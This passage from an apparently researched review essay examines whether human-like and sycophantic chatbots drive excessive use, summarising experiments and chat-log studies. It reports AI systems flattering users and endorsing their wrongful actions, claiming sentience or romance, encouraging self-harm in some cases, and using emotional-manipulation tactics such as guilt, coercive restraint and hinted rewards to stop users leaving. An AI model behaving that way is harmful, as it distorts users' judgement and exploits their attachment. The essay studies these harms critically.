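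The second figure probably overstates what people believed. When participants described in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. About a third mentioned the flow of the conversation, and nearly a quarter mentioned how well it understood their perspective or how fast it replied. People may agree that a chatbot seems conscious when asked on a questionnaire, but pay more attention to its manner while talking to it.

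In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to one of four versions of a chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, informal language and variable response times. It also replied warmly, adapted to the user's style and asked friendly follow-up questions. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to neutral, factual replies.

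A typical user of the most human-like version wrote more than about 60% of those using the least human-like one, a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. This is direct evidence that human-like design can affect behaviour, but the effect may not come from anthropomorphism, because a follow-up question invites an answer whether or not the chatbot seems human. The conversations also lasted no more than about five minutes, so the experiment could not show whether people would have stayed for an hour.

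Human-like design did not make people trust the chatbot more. In a game with real stakes, participants entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to the most and least human-like versions. Results varied by country. Brazilian participants said they were more likely to use the human-like chatbot again, while Japanese participants were less likely to return to a version with human-like features but a matter-of-fact manner. Each country had only about 100 people per version, so these differences are tentative.

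One reason for the lack of trust may be that the human-like versions did not seem more intelligent or competent. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people to rate a language model's mental capacities, then let them revise their answers in a decision task after seeing its advice. People who thought the model more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, but those who thought it more conscious were not. People who attributed more feelings to it tended to follow its advice less.

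These are correlations, but they suggest that anthropomorphism may contribute to prolonged use in more than one way. Ines might accept the chatbot's view of her manager because the chatbot seems intelligent, and keep talking to it because it seems friendly. Making it less friendly would not necessarily make it less persuasive.

### Which studies measured use

Researchers often treat ratings of closeness or engagement as a sign that people will use a chatbot more. Participants in Fang and colleagues' trial could talk for as long as they liked, but the main outcomes were psychological. Other experiments fixed the length of each conversation.

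*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) allowed more freedom. Its 22 participants had to talk to a human-like chatbot called Day for a total of 40 minutes over eight sessions, but they talked for about five times as long. This suggests that people can become absorbed in such a chatbot without being required to keep talking. However, all the participants used the same version, so we can't tell whether they would have talked just as long to a less human-like one.

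| Study | What researchers varied | Evidence about use |
|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Self-reported use after the trial |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice or text, and topic | Voluntary use, compared with psychological outcomes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmth, topic and memory | Choosing to say goodbye, but not voluntary time spent |
| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Appearance, style and sociability | Amount written in a short conversation |
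| *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* | Nothing relevant to human-likeness | Voluntary time beyond the minimum |

Other studies measure only attitudes. For example, *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) separately varied a chatbot's picture, name and style of speech to study trust and perceived risk. This design can show which cue affects an attitude, but not whether the cue makes people use the chatbot more, since someone may trust a chatbot and rarely use it.

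The evidence linking human-like design to attachment is therefore much stronger than the evidence linking it to escalation. To establish a link to escalation, researchers would need to assign people to more or less human-like versions of a chatbot, let them talk freely for months, and compare the hours they spent with the hours they had intended to spend.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

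If anthropomorphism encourages excessive use, reminding people that a chatbot is not human might reduce it. Some lawmakers have already adopted this idea. *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026) describes a New York law that requires companion chatbots to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. In October 2025, California passed a similar law that focuses more on minors.

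Experiments with labels give some evidence that it matters what people think they are talking to. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people exchange personal questions and answers with a partner online. Either a person or a language model had written the partner's answers in advance. In emotional conversations, people felt closer to the AI than to human partners, but only when the researchers had labelled it as human. This seemed to be because the AI revealed more about itself.

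A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* reports that 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language. They revealed more to the one the researchers had introduced as human.

However, these experiments compared people who knew the truth with people the researchers had misled. Someone who opens Replika or ChatGPT already knows it is a chatbot. Participants in the trials by Kirk et al. and Schimmelpfennig et al. also knew this, and many still became attached or found the chatbot human-like. Reminding users of a fact they already accept is unlikely to have the same effect as correcting a false belief.

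Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo made this objection in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they accept that reminders may help in some contexts but doubt that mandatory ones will do much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. Campos-Castillo told Higley there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment.

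They also think reminders that a chatbot is not human could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them or gossip about them, so a reminder might encourage them to reveal more intimate things, which can strengthen attachment. The small labelling experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because participants revealed less when they thought they were talking to a chatbot. But they were meeting it for the first time, and *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* describes research in which a chatbot that talked about itself led users to share deeper thoughts over time.

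People who get comfort from a companion chatbot may already feel sad that it is artificial, and Campos-Castillo also worries, in an opinion paper, that reminding an isolated person of this could worsen suicidal thoughts. The risk is plausible enough to justify care with the wording and timing of reminders, but Campos-Castillo did not test it.

A reminder might also work simply by interrupting the conversation. If Ines started at nine and her chatbot followed New York's three-hour rule, she would see a reminder at midnight, an hour after she had meant to stop. It might make her look at the clock, even if it told her nothing new about the chatbot. Researchers could separate the effect of the message from the effect of the interruption by showing some users the reminder, showing others how long they have been talking, and leaving a third group uninterrupted.

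## Experiments on agreeable chatbots

A chatbot with a robot avatar and a flat, factual manner can still agree with everything its user believes, so several research groups have tested agreement separately from human-likeness. They have good evidence that agreement makes people surer of themselves, but weaker evidence that it keeps them talking, because very few experiments have let people decide how much to use the chatbot.

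### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In 1960 Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to work out what it was. They could propose other sets of three numbers and learn whether each followed the rule. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up" would typically propose 8-10-12, hear that it fit the rule, and grow more confident. But the rule was "numbers going up". Proposing 1-2-3 would have shown that the guess was too narrow, but people rarely proposed a set that their own guess ruled out.

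Wason's participants misled themselves with the examples they chose. Batista and Griffiths changed the task so that a chatbot chose the examples. They argue that if the chatbot picks examples to fit the user's guess, the user will become more confident in it without getting any closer to the truth.

### Why fitted examples teach nothing

Suppose the true rule is "any even numbers". Ines considers only that rule and "even numbers going up by two", and thinks them equally likely. Suppose also that one in five sets of even numbers goes up by two. If she guesses "going up by two", the chatbot shows her a set such as 8-10-12. She would be certain to see such a set if her guess were right, and would have a one in five chance if the other rule were right. Her odds therefore rise from even to 5 to 1, which makes her 83% sure. A second such example makes her 96% sure, and a third more than 99% sure.

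If she had guessed "any even numbers" instead, the chatbot would have drawn its first example from all even numbers, and she would have ended up 83% sure of that rule on average. She grows surer of whichever rule she guesses, but she is equally likely to guess either one, so her average belief in the true rule stays at 50%. If the chatbot had ignored her guess and shown her any set of even numbers, that average would have risen to 83%.

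Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any number of possible rules:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here h is a possible rule, d₀ is what the user has already seen and d₁ is the chatbot's new example. The average is over every guess the user might make and every example the chatbot might then give. The result holds because the user's guess comes from her own beliefs, so the chatbot's examples turn up exactly as often as she expected, and on average she can learn nothing from them. Like the ideal user that Chandra and colleagues simulated, she can go wrong without any bias if she mistakes the examples for impartial evidence.

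### The task with a real chatbot

Batista and Griffiths then tested 557 people, using the hidden rule that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right, from 0 to 100. The first set was always 2-4-6, and the later ones depended on which of five chatbot versions they used.

The default chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with no instructions about how to choose examples. Among people who used it, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those whose chatbot showed random sets of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with the default chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with the random examples. Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they no longer thought they had found it.

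The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. With the confirming chatbot, 8.4% of participants found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points. A chatbot instructed to contradict every guess did only somewhat better, with 14.1% finding the rule. This may be partly because a contradiction can rule out one wrong guess but not a similar one. For example, the set 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but not "going up in equal steps", whereas a random set may rule out both.

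Among people who saw random examples, 16.1% dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot confirmed their guesses. This can't explain the difference in confidence, because even if everyone who dropped out had stayed as confident as before, the average fall with random examples would still have been about 48 points. The drop-out may also be a small sign that people are more willing to stay in a conversation that confirms their ideas, although some may have tired of a puzzle that had become harder.

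The fifth chatbot praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about examples. 11.8% of people found the rule with it, twice as many as with the default chatbot, so the examples seem to have misled people more than praise did. But the task was abstract, nothing depended on it, and it took about five minutes. People might respond differently when a chatbot confirms something they care about.

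### Slanted facts and praise

Steve Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of chatbot agreement on subjects people feel more strongly about. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (2026). In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to validate some participants' views on gun control and to question those of others. A third group discussed gun control with the ordinary version, and a fourth talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

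People's attitudes became more extreme and more certain after talking to the validating chatbot, and less so after talking to the questioning one. The validating chatbot also increased people's belief that they were better than average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and considered it unbiased, but they considered the questioning one highly biased.

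The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave one-sided facts, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. The one-sided facts mainly caused the more extreme and certain attitudes, while validation mainly caused the enjoyment. People may therefore return to a chatbot for its validation but be persuaded by its facts. If Ines's chatbot stopped praising her but still selected facts in her favour, she might enjoy it less and be just as misled. A kind chatbot that gave her both sides might keep her talking for just as long and leave her with a more accurate view of her manager.

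### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a problem closer to Ines's trouble with her manager in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March. They first compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often overall. This appears to mean percentage points, because people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time on general advice questions, and according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, individual models were 38 to 55 points higher.

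Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases, with rates ranging from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen.

Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effect of such advice. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot over eight rounds. An earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), included only two of the experiments, with 1,604 people, and put the overall difference between models and people at 50%.

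In the journal version, people who received endorsing replies felt more in the right than those who received critical ones, by 62% and 43% in the imagined quarrels and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10%. Half of them apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with three quarters of those who received critical replies. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. Such a chatbot might tell Ines she was right to feel hurt by the emails without asking why her manager left her off the list.

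People also trusted the endorsing chatbot more. They rated its ability 6–8% higher and its integrity 6–9% higher, and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions.

### Tone, labels and personal traits

In one of their experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues gave some people a warm, informal chatbot reply and others a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Kirk and colleagues could not separate warmth from agreement in their trial, because steering the model increased both. Cheng and colleagues varied the two independently and found that agreement, not warmth, affected people's judgement.

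Labelling a reply as AI-written did not reduce its influence either. In the other experiment with imagined quarrels, participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted the source less, and were less willing to return to it, than those who were told that a person had. But the reply influenced both groups' views of the quarrel equally. People evidently can accept a verdict from a source they distrust, at least when it is in their favour.

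Cheng and colleagues found that participants' demographics, personality, attitudes to AI and previous experience with it did not alter how much endorsement increased trust or willingness to return. In one experiment, endorsement had a somewhat stronger effect on how right people felt if they had a positive attitude to AI. In another, it had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. Participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective" or "fair", so this impression offers little protection against its influence. These results concern a single conversation or reply, so they do not show that everyone is equally likely to develop a habit of long conversations.

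The experiments had no neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Every participant received either endorsement or criticism, so the greater willingness to return to the endorsing chatbot may partly reflect a dislike of criticism.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. A language model wrote its replies, and a second pass removed any remaining validation. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who used an agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this gives some reason to suspect that criticism, as well as endorsement, contributed to their results.

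The research consisted mainly of five studies with 3,075 people. The longest was a three-week trial with 1,364 participants, chosen to resemble the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. These topics involved actions that might be unwise, so agreeing with participants could harm them.

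People felt more understood by the agreeable chatbot than by the neutral one from the start, and the feeling also grew faster. The researchers erased the chat history after every conversation, so this feeling can grow even when the chatbot has no record of earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory had little effect on how much people liked a chatbot.

People were in a better mood after agreeable conversations than after neutral ones, but this benefit stayed flat or shrank slightly over the three weeks. Their general well-being was no better than with the other chatbots. If Ines feels more understood each night but no happier, that feeling may give her a reason to go back whether or not the conversations help.

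The agreeable chatbot also affected how people saw their friends and family. With the neutral chatbot, people felt more understood by those close to them than by the chatbot, by an average of 0.56 points. With the agreeable one, the gap was only 0.13 points, and people were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask those close to them. They also rated their social lives slightly less satisfying, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent just as much time with other people. The main results did not depend on how many friends people had, how agreeable they were or how much they trusted AI beforehand.

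In another of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three chatbots, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance, and the other 45.4% preferred a chatbot that did not simply agree with them. Those who chose the agreeable chatbot tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

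### How much agreement people want

People may prefer an agreeable chatbot to a critical one without wanting ordinary chatbots to agree with them more than they already do.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with two flattering versions and an "objective" one instructed to put accuracy before agreement. They first asked each version factual questions and repeatedly challenged its answers. The objective version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the most flattering one 9%.

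In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. People also rated the objective version less respectful and less trustworthy. The flattering versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately, so people may have disliked how the objective chatbot disagreed with them more than the disagreement itself.

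This experiment also has a rare measure of engagement, because people could choose how many exchanges to have, up to seven. They averaged 3.57 with the objective chatbot and 3.28 with the most flattering one, which is not a significant difference. The number of exchanges did not differ in a similar experiment on writing emails either. The policy experiment had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest effect.

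In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann found that more flattery can slightly reduce a chatbot's appeal. They had 1,510 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. After saying which way they were leaning, people either decided alone or first talked for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments favoured the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the flattering one's.

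People rated the flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. A small random group actually got the chatbot they chose, so the choice is better evidence than a statement of intent. In the longer trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, by contrast, the agreeable chatbot kept its advantage throughout.

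| Study | Agreeable chatbot compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A critical one | 13% more willing to return |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral one and a challenging one | 54.6% chose the agreeable one |
| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary one | No significant difference in satisfaction or number of exchanges |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary one | Slightly less willing to use it again |

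These results fit together if people like some agreement, but ordinary chatbots already provide about as much as most of them want.

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that even a sycophantic chatbot can broaden someone's view. After talking to the ordinary chatbot, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar decisions than people who had decided alone. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had predicted the opposite. The chatbot favoured each user's side but still raised enough facts and objections to change some minds. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less, perhaps because they had learned to allow for flattery. The more flattering chatbot removed most of this benefit, but did not push people further apart than if they had decided alone. However, people have less at stake in these decisions than in a quarrel or a cherished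 theory, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that agreement could do more harm where someone's identity is involved.

"Agreeable" also covers several kinds of behaviour that may have opposite effects. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People were more inclined to use a chatbot they thought more excited and less inclined to use one they thought more obsequious. Uncritical agreement made almost no difference. Many users dislike flattery when they recognise it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, users expressed serious concerns in about 9% of discussions, for example that constant validation might lead people to cut off their friends. Some users lost motivation when they realised that their confidence in their own work was based on flattery.

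### Why ratings reward agreement

Cheng and colleagues say that training models on users' ratings creates a perverse incentive, because people prefer the same replies that distort their judgement. Users cannot easily correct this through their ratings, since they tend to see an agreeable chatbot as unbiased.

Timing makes this worse. Ines might give a thumbs-up the evening the chatbot tells her an email was hostile, but nobody asks her to rate that reply a month later, when she and her manager are no longer speaking. OpenAI admitted relying too heavily on such short-term feedback for its withdrawn GPT-4o update. The Decoder also reports that Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, claimed developers deliberately trained a model to flatter after users reacted badly to its honest assessments of their personalities.

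The ratings favour agreement less consistently than this account suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between two replies. The preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the strongest preferences for validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favoured agreement with a mistake on only some questions.

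Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, but the imbalance had not grown significantly since 2024, despite the incentive to flatter users. Companies may have settled near the level of flattery that users like best, or public criticism may have restrained them. However, the messages were about economic decisions, so the comparison could have missed a change in how models respond to someone who is upset.

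### What a test of escalation would need

Nearly all these experiments controlled how long people talked, or asked about future use instead of observing it. Someone who says she would return to a chatbot "for similar questions" may mean after her next quarrel rather than every night. In the three-week trial, people were about as likely to complete their sessions with the challenging chatbot as with the agreeable one, but they earned a bonus for completing them.

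Agreement could even make conversations shorter. In a single-session study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their situation enough. A satisfied user might end the conversation sooner, or might return the next night because it was so pleasant. Only a record of people's chatbot use over many nights could show which happens.

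A months-long trial of free use, like the one needed for human-like design, could provide such a record, as long as people's pay did not depend on how much they talked. The chatbot versions would have to differ in how much they agree with users, but not in warmth, memory or the number of follow-up questions. The result depends heavily on which versions are compared, so the trial should include a balanced one, an ordinary one and a more flattering one. Varying praise separately from one-sided facts would show whether people stay because they enjoy validation or because their beliefs keep growing stronger.

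Because escalation is uncommon, the groups would have to be large. If 2% of people with the balanced chatbot and 4% of those with the flattering one regularly used it for far longer than they had intended, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly three times as many as in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. Researchers would also need a rule for withdrawing the flattering version from anyone whose use became harmful.

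## Records of real conversations and commercial apps

Unlike most of these experiments, records of ordinary use show how long people talk to a chatbot by choice, sometimes over many months.

### Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

In March 2026 Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues published *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a study of 19 people who said that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered a public survey, and others were recruited through the Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation for people with such experiences. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067.

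Some of these people started with an ordinary task. One asked for career advice and later began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another had the chatbot play a character from a screenplay they were writing, and developed romantic feelings for it after it wrote love letters. The researchers interviewed many of the participants, whose accounts matched their logs.

Of the 14 people who shared more than one conversation, 12 had their longest one in the first half of their chat history, so conversations did not simply get longer over time. Total use may still have risen, because many short conversations can take more time than a single long one.

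Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no signs of delusion and had no comparison group of unharmed heavy users. Their study can therefore describe what happened in harmful cases, but not how often heavy use leads to harm or which features distinguish the harmful cases.

### How the researchers labelled the messages

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes for things that users and chatbots write, then reduced these to 28. One code covers chatbot messages that express romantic interest, for example, and another covers those that claim or imply sentience. The logs were too long to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A message needed a score of at least 7 to receive most codes, and at least 9 to receive the rest.

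To check Gemini's labels, the researchers rated 560 messages themselves, 20 for each code. Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Some agreement happens by chance, so they also calculated kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority and 0.61 among the humans, so Gemini did almost as well as another person might have.

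Gemini's mistakes were mostly codes it should not have applied. Among the 280 randomly selected messages, Gemini applied a code 49 times and the human majority only 25 times, so the study's percentages are probably too high. Some codes are more reliable than others. Gemini and the humans agreed on 19 of 20 messages about chatbot romance and 19 of 20 about chatbot sentience, but on only 11 of 20 when judging whether the chatbot had attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

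Moore and colleagues found that the chatbots were highly sycophantic, but they put the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 80% in their introduction and more than 70% in a chart caption. Their frequency table lists each code separately, so readers can't use it to resolve the discrepancy. The most common code, positive affirmation, applied to 65% of chatbot messages in the average participant's log. The sycophancy category also includes summaries of what the user has just written (36%), which aren't necessarily flattering.

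The paper also reports in one place that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did. The 15 in the table did so in at least five messages, so the other four did so in fewer than five or none. Chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages in the average log, and at least five times in 18 of the 19 logs.

### What "more than twice as long" means

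The finding that conversations continued more than twice as long after a romantic message, whether from the user or the chatbot, comes from a regression, a method for estimating how one quantity varies with others:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × code + β₂ × position + error

For each message, "code" is 1 if the message expresses romantic interest and 0 otherwise. "Position" is the fraction of the conversation completed. Because the equation uses logarithms, e^β₁ is the ratio of the conversation length remaining after a romantic message to the length remaining after another message at the same position. If β₁ were 0.7, for example, conversations would continue about twice as long after a romantic message.

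This result mainly shows that romantic messages occur in longer conversations, but does not show that conversations become longer once romance begins. The regression compares how many messages remain at the same relative position in each conversation, which is almost the same as comparing total lengths. Suppose one conversation lasts 100 messages and another lasts 1,000. At the halfway point, 50 messages remain in the first and 500 in the second. If only the second contains romance, the regression will link romance to a tenfold difference, even if the romance began at message 900 and changed nothing.

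A few talkative people could also produce much of the association. Two of the 19 participants account for nearly half of the messages, and the regression does not adjust for differences between users. Chatbots wrote about 45,000 romantic messages. If they wrote half of all messages, that is nearly a quarter of their total, but in the average participant's log only 9% of chatbot messages were romantic. Chatbot messages were therefore romantic far more often in the longest logs. The margins of error account for repeated messages from the same person, but this does not separate the effect of romance from the habits of people who talk a lot.

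The result for sentience is less clear because the paper's text and chart caption differ. In the text, with an apparent wording error corrected, messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied sentience were associated with conversations more than 50% longer. The caption groups these messages with romantic ones, which were associated with conversations more than twice as long. The same objections apply to both figures.

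A stronger analysis would compare conversations that had already reached the same length, such as 200 messages, and test whether those with romance in the latest few messages continued longer. It would also compare each user's romantic conversations with their other conversations. Even then, feeling lonely one evening could lead someone both to express love and to keep talking.

Romance and claims of sentience often occurred close together. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual. The chatbot may have been responding to the user, or both may already have been deep in a romantic role-play. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or platonic attachment or misrepresent their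 sentience. A company could test whether such messages prolong use by making this change for a random half of its users.

Long conversations can also be dangerous in themselves. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Users in the study expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can degrade in long conversations.

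### How companion apps answer a goodbye

Saying goodbye clearly signals to a chatbot that the user wants to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by checking how often users say goodbye. They did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. The share was above half in some of the longest conversations, so the people who talk most may also be the most likely to say goodbye.

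The researchers then tested six popular companion apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared set and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two of the researchers classified the replies by hand.

PolyBuzz used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. These five apps averaged 37.4%. Including Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, lowers the average to 31%. Flourish never used such manipulation, so a companion app can evidently do without it.

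The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. But this test cannot show that the companies planned them. On several of the apps, users create the characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling to the user without instruction from the company. A language model may also have learned this behaviour from fiction. Whatever the cause, companies can test for these replies and train their models not to give them.

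De Freitas and colleagues identified six tactics and tested five of them in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each person talked to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. Jessie either wished them well or used one of the tactics. Participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | What it does | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
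|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something worth staying for | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Coercive restraint | Acts as if the user cannot leave without permission | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
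| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not sent it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Ordinary goodbye | Wishes the user well | None | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

The shares in the apps add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people significantly longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, matches the increase in messages but not the increase in time. The most effective tactic, in which Jessie said there was one more thing to say, increased the time about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98.

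Part of this increase may have nothing to do with emotional manipulation. The ordinary goodbye closed the conversation, whereas the other replies gave people something to answer. A friendly question about their evening plans might also have kept them talking a little longer. To separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of having something to answer, the experiment would have needed a reply that was open-ended but not manipulative.

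### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry, guilty and keen to continue they had felt on reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint that there was more to say. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages and words after every tactic. It did not help explain why they stayed longer, probably because many sent a brief complaint and left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained the extra engagement.

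De Freitas and colleagues tested the most effective tactic again with 1,160 people and found that it worked equally well after 5 or 15 minutes of conversation with the companion. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 when the chatbot hinted at something to come and 51 after an ordinary goodbye, while expected enjoyment was about 57 in both cases. People can therefore stay longer without expecting to enjoy it more, which resembles the distinction between wanting and liking. But this curiosity does not require a slot machine's unpredictable schedule, because the chatbot promised something in its next message.

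The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person offered to come back after eight o'clock, even though Jessie had pretended to grab them by the arm. Like Ines, the polite users seem to have treated a program with the manners they would use with a person. Others pushed back, especially after the coercive replies, and asked whether the chatbot was threatening them.

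Some participants complained on Reddit that the companion was "clingy" and "possessive" and compared it to controlling former partners. De Freitas and colleagues then asked 1,137 people to read a short exchange and rate how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after coercive restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 43 after the hint that there was more to say. The last average was not significantly different from the average for the neutral reply.

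The tactic that kept people longest was also one of the least likely to put them off, although they still recognised it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that looked only at time spent and cancelled accounts would have little reason to remove it.

The effect is too small to explain hours of daily use. Someone who stayed an extra 82 seconds every night would spend about 41 more minutes a month with the chatbot. The experiments tested only one goodbye per person, so repeated attempts might have a larger effect, or people might learn to ignore them.

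A chatbot can also encourage people to keep talking at every point in a conversation. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companions that ended every turn with a follow-up question. When one participant said that talking had made him feel better, the conversation might naturally have ended, but his companion asked him to describe the feeling. Another companion wished its user a good day at school and asked to hear about it that night. Such questions could add far more time than a single manipulative goodbye, but these are users' own accounts, and some users may have welcomed the questions.

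### Emotional use among ChatGPT's heaviest users

Companion apps attract people who want company, so they are a poor guide to general-purpose chatbots. Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, focusing on its spoken mode. To protect privacy, a language model checked each conversation for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language or pet names, and no human read the conversations.

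The researchers compared "power users", who had at least one day of exceptionally heavy voice use, with a random sample of voice users. Every sign was more common among the power users, and some were more than twice as common. But among about 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English, most triggered any given sign in less than 1% of their conversations, if at all. Each sign appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users for that sign, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

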